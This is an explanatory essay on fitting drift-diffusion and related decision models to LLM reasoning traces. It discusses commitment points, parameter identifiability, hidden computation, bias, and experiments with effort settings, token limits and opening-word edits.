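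The first right answer is an especially unreliable sign of commitment when a question has few options, because a guess is more likely to be right. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random at each of the ten points would give its first right answer at the second point on average. About 80 percent of the trace would then seem to come after the model had committed to an answer, even though it was only guessing. This matters less for open-ended maths problems such as those in MATH-500, where a guess is rarely right.

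Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. Ten traces could each jump from complete uncertainty to complete certainty, the first after 10 percent of its length, the second after 20 percent, and so on. Average certainty would then rise steadily to the end, even though no single trace became gradually more certain, and on average 45 percent of the text would follow the jump. A diffusion model assumes gradual change within each trace, so researchers would need to look at individual traces before taking a rising average as support for it.

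Text after the commitment point can also look more useless than it is, because researchers identify that point in hindsight. Suppose a model reaches an answer and then checks it, and the check confirms the answer in nine runs out of ten and corrects it in the tenth. The commitment point falls before the check in the nine runs, where the check seems to achieve nothing, but after it in the tenth, because the answer changed. Text after commitment therefore never includes a check that changed the answer, even though removing all the checks would lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

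### Commitment in a diffusion model

A diffusion process also has a commitment point before it ends, even when it involves no surplus text at all. Take the preferred answer to be whichever boundary X is closer to. If X starts halfway between the boundaries, the preference changes for the last time when X leaves the midpoint and reaches a boundary without coming back. The average length of this final stretch is

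Mean time after the last change = (b coth(vb/s²) − s²/v) / v

where b is half the boundary separation and coth(x) is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ − e⁻ˣ). With the baseline values from before (v = 1, a = 2 and s = 1), the final stretch averages 0.31 out of a mean decision time of 0.76, or 41 percent. Doubling the boundary separation raises accuracy from 88 to 98 percent and the share to 56 percent.

In an accurate model, about half of a trace could follow the last change of answer without any of it being wasted. The model favours one answer throughout that stretch but has not yet gathered as much evidence as it requires. A much larger share would be better grounds to suspect that some of the text is not part of the decision. The range that Zhai and colleagues report looks larger, but they measure from the first right answer instead of the last change. A two-choice diffusion process first leans towards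 the right answer almost immediately, so a high figure on that measure is not evidence against such a process.

The formula also predicts that making a model more cautious will increase both its accuracy and the average number of tokens after the last change. If the number of tokens increases but accuracy does not, on questions the model sometimes gets wrong, the model is probably just writing more.

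### How later text distorts a fit

Any text the model writes after it has decided belongs to the non-decision component. If the amount of this text varies, it can be mistaken for caution, as with the occasional write-ups that distort EZ-diffusion's estimates.

Suppose that in one condition a model stops writing as soon as it has decided, and in another it then reviews its working, which doubles the length of every trace. The decisions are the same, so accuracy stays at 88 percent, but the mean trace length rises from 0.76 to 1.52 and the variance rises from 0.34 to 1.37.

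| | Stops at the decision | Writes as much again |
|---|---|---|
| True drift rate | 1 | 1 |
| True boundary separation | 2 | 2 |
| True non-decision component (mean) | 0 | 0.76 |
| EZ estimate of drift rate | 1 | 0.71 |
| EZ estimate of boundary separation | 2 | 2.83 |
| EZ estimate of non-decision component | 0 | 0 |

Applied to the doubled traces, EZ-diffusion would yield estimates of 41 percent more caution and 29 percent weaker evidence, with no sign of the extra writing. Fitting the whole distribution of lengths would not help, because a diffusion process with a drift rate of 0.71 and a boundary separation of 2.83 produces exactly the same distribution and the same accuracy as the doubled traces.

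An analyst can make the same mistake when comparing questions. If a model reviews its whole argument after a geometry problem but not after an arithmetic problem, it will seem more cautious about geometry. Asking the model to explain its answer clearly might have a similar effect if it starts drafting the explanation inside the trace.

One remedy is to fit the model only to the text before each trace's commitment point, but if the decision is a diffusion process, this would discard its final stretch, which is 41 percent of the decision at the baseline settings. The remaining text would end at the last change of preference rather than at a boundary, so the usual formulas would no longer apply.

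Commitment measurements would be more useful for checking a fit to whole traces. An experimenter could interrupt traces at regular points in both conditions and plot the probability of the final answer. If the new condition adds text mainly where this probability has already levelled off, the extra length is probably wording. If the probability is still climbing through the added text, the model is probably still gathering evidence, and higher caution is a better explanation. The experimenter should also interrupt traces that end in wrong answers, since a model may settle on a wrong answer earlier or later than on a right one.

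### Computation outside the trace

Trace length can also miss part of a decision. A model does a large amount of computation for every token, and some of it may advance the answer without appearing in the text. Asked to factor 1,003, one model might write out tests of 3, 7, 11, 13 and 17 as divisors. Another might write 17 × 59 in its first line because it found or recalled the factors internally. The second model's trace would be shorter, but its decision did not necessarily take less computation.

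The results for gpt-oss-120b without a trace suggest that this already happens on fairly simple tasks, unless the model wrote out its reasoning in the answer instead. It may be spreading to harder tasks, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A diffusion model can represent this hidden work as a head start for the right answer. Suppose that X starts at 1.4 instead of 1, on a scale where 2 is the right answer. This differs from response bias, which favours the same answer on every question. With the other baseline settings unchanged, accuracy is 96 percent, the mean is 0.51 and the variance is 0.27. EZ-diffusion would return a drift rate of 1.39, a boundary separation of 2.22 and a non-decision component of −0.22, or minus 220 tokens.

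The analyst would at least know something was wrong if the estimate were negative, because a negative amount of writing is impossible. But if each trace also contained 300 tokens of ordinary wording, the estimate would be a believable 80 tokens. The analyst would then conclude that the model had stronger evidence and more caution than it really had while writing the trace.

Hidden work also complicates comparisons between older and newer models. If the newer model's traces are shorter and just as accurate, it may have better evidence combined with lower caution, use fewer words, or do more of the work before it starts to write. Researchers could measure this early work by asking both models to answer immediately, with no trace and no working in the reply. Accuracy above chance would show that a model had made progress before its first token. Researchers could then choose questions on which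 immediate answers are close to chance, so that more of the decision has to happen in the trace.

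## Whether the parameters can be identified from answers and lengths

On questions where trace length seems to measure how long the decision took, a researcher still has to estimate caution, evidence quality, response bias and the non-decision component from the answers and lengths. This can go wrong in four ways, and more data reliably fixes only one of them.

| Problem | Example | Would more runs help? |
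|---|---|---|
| Two settings of the parameters predict exactly the same data | Noise, drift rate and boundaries all double | No |
| Two settings predict different data, but a realistic sample is too small to show it | The starting point varies a little between runs | Yes |
| Two different models predict the same data, or nearly the same | Boundaries that close in over time, or a drift rate that varies between runs | Only if the predictions differ |
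| The estimates are precise but mean something else | A review written after the decision looks like caution | No |

A model is *identifiable* if no two settings of its parameters predict the same data, so the term covers only the problem in the top row. The Quad model is not identifiable from two error rates alone, whereas LaRT has been proven identifiable. That proof doesn't rule out the problem in the bottom row, so LaRT's latent speed can still have several causes.

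### The scale of the noise

The diffusion model's parameters can't be identified until the analyst fixes one of them, usually s, because multiplying v, a, z and s by the same number k changes none of the model's predictions. In the formula for accuracy, for example, 2(kv)(kz)/(ks)² equals 2vz/s². Answers and lengths can therefore determine only ratios such as v/s and a/s. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* gives s = 0.1 as the convention, but some researchers use s = 1, so a boundary separation of 0.2 in one paper can mean the same as 2 in another.

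The noise can be fixed at any value, but using the same value in every condition assumes that the noise doesn't change between conditions. Suppose a higher sampling temperature lowers accuracy from 88 to 78 percent, the average trace from 760 to 565 tokens, and the estimates of v and a by 20 percent each. Either the evidence got weaker and the model became less cautious, or only the noise changed, from 1 to 1.25. Both explanations predict the same answers and lengths, so no number of runs can show which is correct.

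Donkin, Brown and Heathcote, in *The overconstraint of response time models*, point out that researchers had always fixed the noise in every condition, although fixing it in one is enough if the conditions share another parameter. They reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect stimuli at five levels of contrast. The levels came in random order, so it was reasonable to assume that people used the same boundaries for all five. These shared boundaries gave the levels a common unit of evidence, so the noise could vary between them. The estimated noise at the lowest contrast was 79 percent of the noise at the highest. The model also fitted much better than one with fixed noise, even after a penalty for its four extra parameters.

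A shared parameter is harder to find for language models. An LLM reads the whole question before it starts to reason, so it might require more evidence for questions that look hard, even if they come in random order. Boundaries may also differ between two temperature settings, because changing the temperature also changes how the model samples the tag that closes the trace. Two different LLMs have no parameter that must be equal, so an analyst can compare their values of a/s, which is caution relative to noise, but can't tell which has the higher threshold.

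The simplest remedy is to keep the temperature fixed and compare percentage changes. If an instruction to be careful raises *a* by 15 percent in one LLM and 5 percent in another, the comparison doesn't depend on the unit of evidence, as long as the instruction doesn't change the noise.

### Can these models fit any data?

In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) made the more radical argument that diffusion models and linear ballistic accumulators can fit any data if the drift rate can vary between trials in any way the analyst likes.

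A simplified case shows why. Without noise, X moves in a straight line. If each boundary is 1 unit from the start, a run that ends in "no" after 500 tokens must have had a drift rate of 2 units per thousand tokens towards "no". A "yes" after 800 tokens needs a drift rate of 1.25 towards "yes", and a "no" after 2,000 tokens needs 0.5 towards "no". Some collection of drift rates therefore reproduces any observed set of answers and lengths exactly.

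The model becomes testable again if the drift rates must stay the same when only caution changes. Doubling the distance to the boundaries must then double every length, to 1,000, 1,600 and 4,000 tokens, and real traces might not double. Jones and Dzhafarov's result depends on dropping this requirement and, for the diffusion model, on letting the noise be as small as the analyst likes.

According to *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), a reply published the same year, the result is unsurprising, and nobody had proposed such a flexible model in over half a century of research. In the models psychologists use, the drift rate varies according to a normal distribution, which has a single peak and a fixed shape. Unlike a model that can fit any data, these models can fail. The one that Hellmann and Pachur fitted to choices between simple gambles predicted response times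 poorly.

Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, then restored most of the restrictions. The distribution of drift rates had to have a single peak and stay the same when caution changed, and the noise had to be as strong as in the standard model. Variation in the drift rate could still closely mimic variation in the starting point, and for the linear ballistic accumulator it could do so exactly. This result is much narrower than the first, but it means a good fit can't show that the starting point varies.

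The reply seems right about the models in use, but it depends on the shape of the drift-rate distribution, and a normal distribution may not suit reasoning traces. If an LLM recalls on some runs that 1,003 is 17 × 59 and tries one divisor after another on the rest, its drift rates would have two peaks. Adding a second peak because one seems to fit the data poorly brings the analyst closer to the model that can fit anything, so the analyst should choose the shape before looking at the lengths.

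The starting point is simpler to model for LLMs than for people, whose expectations shift from one trial to the next. Before generating the first token, a language model is in essentially the same state on every run of a prompt, so an analyst has good reason to assume that its starting point doesn't vary.

### Boundaries that close in

In some versions of the diffusion model, the boundaries move closer together during a decision, so people settle for less evidence as time passes, and late answers are less accurate than early ones. But fixed boundaries produce the same pattern if the drift rate varies between runs, because runs with weak evidence are slower and more often wrong.

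When boundaries close over time, their starting distance from the midpoint also trades off against the non-decision component. Suppose each boundary moves towards the midpoint by 1 unit per 1,000 tokens. A boundary that starts 2 units away with a non-decision component of 100 tokens will be 1.6 units away when the trace reaches 500 tokens. So will one that starts 1.9 units away with a non-decision component of 200 tokens, and the two will match at every later length. Their predictions still differ slightly because the decision starts at different times, but simulations have repeatedly shown that analysts recover such parameters poorly. Recovery improves substantially when researchers can measure non-decision time separately on each trial, as they can with brain recordings. For a reasoning trace, they could get a similar measurement by counting the tokens that restate the question or write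 up the conclusion.

Researchers can also interrupt a trace and measure how strongly the model prefers each answer. This preference should be equally strong at the end of short and long traces if the boundaries are fixed, but weaker at the end of long traces if the boundaries close in. The test works only if the elicited preference tracks X and the model stops writing soon after it decides. It would be useful for any LLM trained with a length penalty, because the penalty may act like a deadline, and people are more likely to lower their standards over time when they face one.

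### Two kinds of bias

A user's remark that 1,003 is surely prime could affect an LLM in two ways. It could shift the starting point towards "yes" without biasing how the model processes the evidence. Or it could shift the drift rate, so that the model treats every piece of evidence as a little more favourable to "yes" than it should.

The answers alone can't distinguish a shift in the starting point from a change in the drift rate. With the usual baseline (v = 1, a = 2, s = 1), moving the start from 1 to 1.4 has exactly the same effect on accuracy as adding 0.548 to the drift rate when the favoured answer is right and subtracting 0.548 when it is wrong. The table compares the two when the favoured answer is "yes".

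| | Shifted start | Shifted drift rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when "yes" is right | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy when "no" is right | 71% | 71% |
| "Yes" is right: tokens for "yes" and "no" answers | 493, 957 | 590, 590 |
| "No" is right: tokens for "yes" and "no" answers | 493, 957 | 937, 937 |

Reasoning lengths make it easy to tell whether a bias toward "yes" comes from a shifted starting point or a shifted drift rate. If the starting point is shifted, "yes" answers come sooner than "no" answers to the same question. If the drift rate is shifted, the two answers take equally long, but both take longer on questions where "no" is correct.

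A developer who hoped to fix the bias by making the model think longer would want to know whether it came from a shifted start or a shifted drift rate, because more reasoning corrects a shifted start much better. If the boundary separation doubles and the start stays 0.4 above the midpoint, accuracy when "no" is the right answer rises from 71 to 96 percent. With the shifted drift rate, it rises only to 86 percent.

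### Small variations between runs

The full diffusion model adds three parameters to the usual four to describe how much the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary between trials. These three are hard to estimate, even when the analyst knows the right shape for each distribution.

Even a large variation in the starting point is hard to detect with 250 runs. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 2, and the starting point varies evenly between 0.6 and 1.4 instead of staying at 1. Accuracy falls from 88.1 to 86.6 percent, the mean length falls from 762 to 731 tokens, and wrong answers become 59 tokens shorter than right ones on average. Each effect is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2 percentage points for accuracy, 37 tokens for the mean length, and 100 tokens for the difference between wrong and right answers. It would take about 3,000 runs for the 59-token difference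 to be twice its standard error.

The main parameters are much easier to identify. At the baseline settings, EZ-diffusion's estimate of boundary separation (caution) has a standard error of about 5 percent with 250 runs. If the model's assumptions hold, an experimenter would need about 1,000 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in caution.

### Treating changing evidence as constant

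The evidence in a trace may come in bursts. An analyst who can measure these bursts could average the drift rate over each trace and then use the ordinary formulas, though these assume a constant rate. Psychologists have often done this in studies of choice where the drift rate depends on which option a person is looking at.

Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Time-averaged drift approximations are inconsistent for inference in drift diffusion models* that the resulting estimate can converge to the wrong value as the data grow. Their proof uses a single boundary and a drift rate that falls to zero at a known time. For example, suppose the boundary is 1 unit from the start, and the drift rate is 1 for the first 1,000 tokens and 0 after that. With s = 1, their formulas imply that the estimate of the initial drift rate converges to 1.72, although the true value is 1.

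The error arises because the average covers the time up to the end of the run, and chance partly determines when a run ends. If a run ends late, noise moved X the rest of the way after the drift had stopped, but the method attributes too much of that progress to the early drift. In simulations of choices between two options, the same shortcut gave wrong estimates of the effect of attention and could lead to false conclusions in hypothesis tests.

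Scoring how much each step of a trace helped and then averaging the scores would be the same mistake. The alternative is to let the drift rate change from step to step in the fitted model, which takes more computing but uses the same measurements.

### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

These problems could be minor or fatal in practice. Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, tested how well experts cope with them. Twenty students at the University of Basel judged whether clouds of moving dots were drifting left or right. In easy trials, 20 percent of the dots moved together, and in hard trials 10 percent did. Some blocks of trials stressed speed, with a "too slow" message after 0.8 seconds, and others stressed accuracy. In some blocks, one direction was twice as common as the other, which encouraged a response bias. Each student completed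 2,808 trials after practice.

The organisers used these trials to build 14 data sets, each with two conditions that differed in difficulty, caution, bias, some combination of these, or nothing. They sent the data to 17 teams of modellers, who all used different methods, without revealing what differed. For every data set, each team had to say whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time were each higher in one condition, higher in the other, or the same in both, which made 56 judgements per team.

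The teams were right 71 percent of the time on average, and individual teams ranged from 62 to 84 percent. A team that reported no difference every time would have scored 52 percent, because 29 of the 56 correct answers were "the same". So the models clearly extracted information, but the teams did only modestly better than this trivial strategy.

| Method | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Simple diffusion model | 74% |
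| Full diffusion model | 73% |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | 66% |
| Summary statistics, no fitted model | 74% |

The extra parameters of the full model did not help. The best team used EZ2, the version of EZ-diffusion that also estimates the starting point. Two teams did well without fitting a model, using rules based on summary statistics. Dutilh and colleagues add that these teams relied on years of experience with the models.

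When only the instructions about speed and accuracy differed, teams using diffusion models tended to wrongly find a difference in non-decision time as well as the real one in caution, and teams using linear ballistic accumulators tended to wrongly find a difference in ease. Leaving out the judgements about non-decision time raised the best score to 93 percent. Some of the remaining errors may have been faults in the answer key. In three data sets, most teams did not find a bias that the organisers had tried to induce, but the students' answers suggest that the attempt had no effect when the instructions stressed accuracy.

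The false alarms are the most worrying result for reasoning traces. Non-decision time corresponds to wordiness, and one of the main reasons to fit a diffusion model is to separate caution from wordiness. The experts had trouble separating caution from non-decision time, even though the task suits the model far better than a trace of several thousand tokens does.

Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, suggest that the task itself caused some of the false alarms. The standard model assumes that evidence starts to flow abruptly, but the visual system seems to need around 400 milliseconds to form a full impression of the dots' direction. When they refitted the data with a drift rate and noise that rise gradually, they got a better fit and more meaningful estimates. If they are right, the teams estimated the model's parameters quite well, but the model was slightly wrong. A reasoning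 trace that moves gradually from restating a question to solving it also has no abrupt start, so it could mislead an analyst in the same way.

A believable estimate from a poorly fitting model proves little, because the answers alone may have produced it. That would explain why the preferences Hellmann and Pachur estimated were believable even where the response time predictions were poor.

### Averaging over unlike questions

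Processing trees avoid the problems with boundaries and noise, but pooling answers from unlike people or items can distort their estimates. Suppose a researcher applies the Quad model to equal numbers of two kinds of words, with D at 0.8 and G at 0.5 throughout. For the first kind, the association is active 60 percent of the time (AC = 0.6) and the LLM overcomes it 90 percent of the time (OB = 0.9). For the second, both figures are 10 percent. If a neutral condition is used to determine D, the pooled answers give the correct average AC of 0.35, but they give an OB of 0.79 when the average over words is 0.5. The OB estimate is too high because most of the active associations come from the first kind of word.

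Pooling also makes estimates look more precise than they are. If a researcher tests a model on 20 words, 50 times each, and 80 percent of the answers are right, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But if accuracy varies between words with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for words in general is about 3.6 points.

Pooling questions of different difficulty also distorts the estimates from diffusion models. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of runs from two questions with the same boundary separation of 2, one easy (drift rate v = 2) and one hard (v = 0.5). EZ-diffusion recovers the boundary separation almost exactly, but it estimates a drift rate of 0.90, when the average is 1.25, and a non-decision component of minus 86 tokens.

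Psychologists deal with this by fitting hierarchical models, which give each person and item its own parameters. With an LLM, a researcher can also collect enough runs to fit each question separately and see how much the parameters differ before deciding whether to pool them.

### What helps and what hurts with language models

Repeated sampling is the biggest advantage. The Basel students needed nearly two hours each to produce their trials, while an LLM could produce 1,000 runs in each of two conditions with about 1.5 million tokens, without getting tired or improving with practice. Some models also expose the probabilities of their next tokens. Measuring these probabilities partway through a trace might provide a unit of evidence that stays the same across temperatures, which answers and lengths can't, but researchers would first have to show that the measurements behave like X.

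The high accuracy of current models makes the parameters harder to identify. Suppose an LLM gets a question right 99.5 percent of the time and an experimenter runs it 250 times. More than a quarter of such experiments would contain no errors, and about one in eight would contain three or more. With the same variance in length, EZ-diffusion's estimate of caution would be 26 percent higher with no errors (counted as half an error) than with three. The experimenter would need harder questions, ideally ones the model gets right about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

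Length caps and repetition loops can distort the estimates even more. The table shows what EZ-diffusion would return for the baseline model if accuracy stayed the same. In the second row, one run in a hundred gets stuck in a loop and ends at 10,000 tokens. In the third, a cap of 1,500 tokens cuts off the longest tenth of the traces.

| Data | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Non-decision component |
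|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 0 tokens |
| 1 percent loops | 0.73 | 2.73 | −564 tokens |
| Cap at 1,500 tokens | 1.17 | 1.71 | 148 tokens |

The loops produce an impossible negative value, which makes the problem easy to notice. The cap's effect is harder to notice because it makes the model look less cautious and wordier than it is without producing a suspicious value. An analyst should identify loops from the text and remove them by a rule chosen beforehand, and set the cap so high that almost no other trace reaches it.

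Rounding token counts matters only for short traces. Rounding to multiples of 64, as in Lee and Lai's data for o3-mini, adds about 340 to the variance. That is negligible if lengths have a standard deviation of 580 tokens. If the standard deviation is 30, the variance grows by 38 percent, and the estimate of caution rises by 8 percent. Several of the averages for o3-mini were under 100 tokens, so the standard deviations in those data could be this small. Greedy decoding is a worse problem than any of these flaws because it leaves no distribution of lengths to fit.

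### A simulation to run first

Before fitting a model to real traces, a researcher could test whether the method works on artificial traces, where the true causes are known.

1. Generate answers and lengths from several processes: a diffusion model with fixed boundaries, one with boundaries that close in, and one whose drift rate jumps partway through. Add varying amounts of writing before and after the decision.
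2. Generate another set with no decision process at all, by drawing lengths from a log-normal distribution and marking a fixed share of the answers as wrong at random.
3. Add the flaws of the real data, including the same cap, the same rounding and the same share of loops.
4. Make pairs of conditions that differ in caution, evidence quality, response bias, wordiness, a combination of these, or nothing. Give them to an analyst who doesn't know which is which.
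5. Count how often the analyst identifies the right change and how often they report one that isn't there. Repeat this with 50, 250 and 1,000 runs per condition.

The researcher should decide in advance what counts as success, such as detecting a 20 percent change in caution four times out of five, with false alarms in no more than one pair in twenty. The set with no decision process is an important control because if the fitted model returns believable values of caution for it, believable values from real traces would mean very little.

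The choice of software also affects the test. Some fast methods use neural networks trained on simulated data. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* that these networks can behave unpredictably when real data are unlike any of the simulated data. In their tests, networks that first estimated each model's parameters were better at comparing models than networks that compared them directly. Researchers who use such tools should test them on some data that none of the candidate models could have produced, to see whether the software gives a confident wrong answer.

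An analyst who has only answers and lengths cannot tell some pairs of models apart. For example, a model that doubles the length of every trace by reviewing its work can look the same as a more cautious model with weaker evidence. The researcher should run the test a second time, adding simulated readings of the preferred answer at regular points in each trace. If the analyst can then distinguish the two models, the real experiment should interrupt traces to take these readings from the start.

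## Whether an intervention moves only the parameter it should

Researchers can use simulated traces to test whether a method recovers the causes they built in, but to test whether estimates from real traces are correctly described by names such as "caution", they have to intervene on a real model. The main test is *selective influence*, which requires that a manipulation aimed at one process change only that process's parameter. For example, an instruction to be careful should widen the boundary separation and leave the drift rate, starting point and non-decision component unchanged.

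If the drift rate also rises, the instruction may have improved the evidence, perhaps by prompting the AI model to use a better method. Alternatively, the diffusion model may describe the traces wrongly, attributing the effects of one process to another. In human experiments, interventions have mostly changed only the parameter they should, though instructions to be accurate also raised people's non-decision time a little.

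To pass, an intervention has to move the target parameter and change the others by no more than a margin the researcher chose beforehand. Showing that the other changes are statistically insignificant isn't enough, because almost every change is insignificant in a small sample.

Nobody has yet run the full test on reasoning traces, since it needs fitted parameters. But a pure change in caution has consequences that researchers can check without a fit. With a drift rate of 1, noise of 1 and an unbiased start, the diffusion model gives these figures:

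| Boundary separation | Accuracy | Mean trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 231 tokens |
| 2 | 88% | 762 tokens |
| 3 | 95% | 1,358 tokens |

Raising caution always lengthens the trace, but each increase improves accuracy less than the last. It doesn't change how much information the model gets from each token.

### Is an effort setting a boundary?

The effort setting, which seems the obvious way to change a reasoning model's caution, hardly changed the length of the two gpt-oss models' arithmetic traces in Hu and Wang's six tasks. It had a larger but still modest effect on logic and relational reasoning, where traces were already longer.

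The correlation between trace length and human response time barely changed with effort. After a standard transformation, it averaged 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Hu and Wang compared the settings in pairs and got Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43. A factor of 0.41 means that the data are about 2.4 times as likely if effort makes no difference as if it does. By convention that is inconclusive, since even moderate evidence for no difference requires a factor below one third. Effort also made almost no difference to how consistently the models wrote more for harder arithmetic.

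However, the flat correlation is weak evidence about caution, because a change in caution alone would also leave it nearly flat. For example, cutting the boundary separation from 2 to 1 shortens the trace from 482 tokens to 190 on an easy question with a drift rate of 2, and from 924 to 245 on a hard question with a drift rate of 0.5. The hard question still gets the longer trace, so trace lengths would still track human times even though caution had halved.

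Hu and Wang conclude that the setting puts an upper limit on the trace and does not control how the model spends its tokens. Such a cap changes only the traces that would have exceeded it, whereas a lower boundary shortens easy traces too. The steady arithmetic lengths fit a cap, but they would also fit a lower boundary if most of a short trace is wording that plays no part in the decision. The distribution of lengths could distinguish the two explanations, since a cap makes traces pile up just below the limit. Hu and Wang used greedy decoding, so their data contain no such distribution.

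The result is clearer on harder questions. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) ran the same two gpt-oss models to completion at low or medium effort on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro. They then cut a high-effort trace for the same question at the same number of tokens and measured which answer the model preferred at that point. The completed lower-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the truncated high-effort ones. A cap on length alone can't explain this, because cutting a trace short doesn't make the model reach its answer sooner.

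A lower boundary can explain it, at least in part. Suppose the boundary separation is 1 at low effort and 2 at high effort, and the drift rate is 1 in both cases. Completed low-effort runs are then right 73 percent of the time, but high-effort runs cut at the same lengths favour the right answer only about 67 percent of the time. This is because a low-effort run ends when its evidence is strong, while a high-effort run is cut regardless of how strong its evidence is.

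The same calculation predicts that, among runs still unfinished after 230 tokens, low-effort runs will favour the right answer 59 percent of the time and high-effort runs 66 percent, because any low-effort run with a stronger leaning would already have ended. Carlon and colleagues found that most of the advantage of lower effort at 512 tokens came from finishing earlier, and that the differences among unfinished runs were smaller and went in both directions. They also found that high effort can reach a higher final accuracy if the model is allowed to finish, as a wider boundary predicts.

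On hard questions, the effort setting changes when these models stop, so it is more like a boundary than a cap, although terser writing at low effort could produce some of the same results. On easy questions, the setting does very little, which may be why Vankov and colleagues saw almost no effect on accuracy in five of their six tasks.

### Deadlines and requests to be brief

People under time pressure decide on less evidence, so a deadline should lower a language model's boundary if the model has one. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. Its traces became 12 to 17 percent shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. Raising the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median trace on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. At the tightest limit, only 1.9 percent of traces stayed within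 it. If the model had adjusted its boundary to the limit, it would have written much less when the limit was tight.

Another instruction, to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, worked better. On MMLU-Pro it cut the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. When the experimenters stopped every trace at 512 tokens, accuracy was 63.5 percent with the instruction and 59.7 percent without it. The instruction also raised the share of traces that had finished with the right answer by that point from 18.2 to 31.9 percent.

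The early finishes are consistent with a lower boundary, but a lower boundary should have made the unfinished traces less accurate than ordinary unfinished traces, and they were 2.7 points more accurate. The instruction apparently led the model to make more progress per token, either by leaving out words or by doing the useful work first. A diffusion model fitted to these traces would probably return a higher drift rate, and an experimenter who had meant to change only caution would have to report that the manipulation was not selective.

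### Larger budgets and biased judgements

More caution should correct a bias that comes from a shifted starting point much better than one that comes from a shifted drift rate.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether longer thinking reduces six biases known from human psychology. Kraishan gave seven models 30 decision scenarios, each in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature. In the anchoring tests, for example, the feature was a number that might shift an estimate towards it. The bias score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the irrelevant feature moved the model's choice. A positive score means that the choice moved in the direction seen in people. For the reasoning models, Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 thinking tokens.

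The limits turned out to be a poor way of controlling how much the models wrote:

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 wrote the same amount at every limit because the service relaying the requests converted every limit to the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit on 79 percent of calls. Only Claude's reasoning varied much in length, from nothing with thinking off to about 620 tokens, and the size of its biases didn't change reliably across that range.

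Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.16, and extra reasoning did not reliably reduce it. If Claude became more cautious as it wrote more, the lack of a reliable reduction suggests that the anchor affects how Claude weighs the evidence rather than where it starts. But the extra tokens may not have been part of the decision. The scenarios have no correct answers, so we can't check whether caution increased by looking for a rise in accuracy. Asking Claude to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which fell just short of significance.

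### Changing the first word

A trace's opening word gives the model no new information about the problem, so changing it is a promising way to alter only caution. Liu and colleagues replaced long-trace openings ("Okay" or "Alright") with short-trace ones ("To" or "First"), and the reverse, while keeping the text that followed. The table shows their results on MATH-500 when they kept the next 49 tokens. Each cell gives the average number of tokens after that point and the accuracy.

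| Opening | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" or "First", unedited | 354, 66.5% | 333, 75.8% | 337, 58.6% |
| "Okay" or "Alright", changed to "To" | 1,368, 73.5% | 2,133, 88.4% | 2,236, 79.3% |
| "To" or "First", changed to "Okay" | 2,806, 77.6% | 1,786, 86.4% | 2,272, 78.1% |
| "Okay" or "Alright", unedited | 3,503, 78.0% | 2,960, 88.3% | 3,253, 81.7% |

Within each model, accuracy rises with length along nearly a single curve, steep at first and then almost flat. We would expect this if only caution changed, because when the evidence stays the same, accuracy depends only on the amount of reasoning. The clearest example is Llama-8B's two edited conditions, where the preserved text came from opposite kinds of opening but the traces ended up with nearly the same length and accuracy.

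This is the closest any of these experiments comes to selective influence on caution, but the evidence is weaker because other accounts predict a similar curve. A model might have learned that text beginning with "Okay" contains several rounds of checking, and write those rounds routinely without comparing its evidence with a threshold. The averages also pool 500 questions, and all three models learned to reason by distillation, which seems to weaken the link between length and difficulty.

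The effect also depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues changed "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" on a set of programming problems, Qwen-1.5B's remaining trace shrank only from 3,554 tokens to 3,141, and its accuracy stayed at about 65 percent. Either a small reduction in caution on the flat part of the curve or a reduction in wording would produce this result.

Liu and colleagues also studied how the opening word can affect the trace long after it appears. Most of its effect on the model's next-token probabilities occurred at a small share of positions. When they blocked the model's attention to the word at those positions, the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" traces shrank by 51 to 96 percent. The word therefore keeps affecting the model throughout the trace, which is consistent with it setting either a threshold or a writing style at the start.

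### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) reports an experiment in which longer reasoning made answers worse, which more caution should never do. Seven models answered 31 questions that nobody can settle, such as forecasts with no track record, and 14 control questions about sums and probabilities. The prompt asked for a direct answer, about 3, 7 or 15 steps of reasoning, or reasoning with no limit on steps. These were ordinary language models that reasoned because the prompt told them to.

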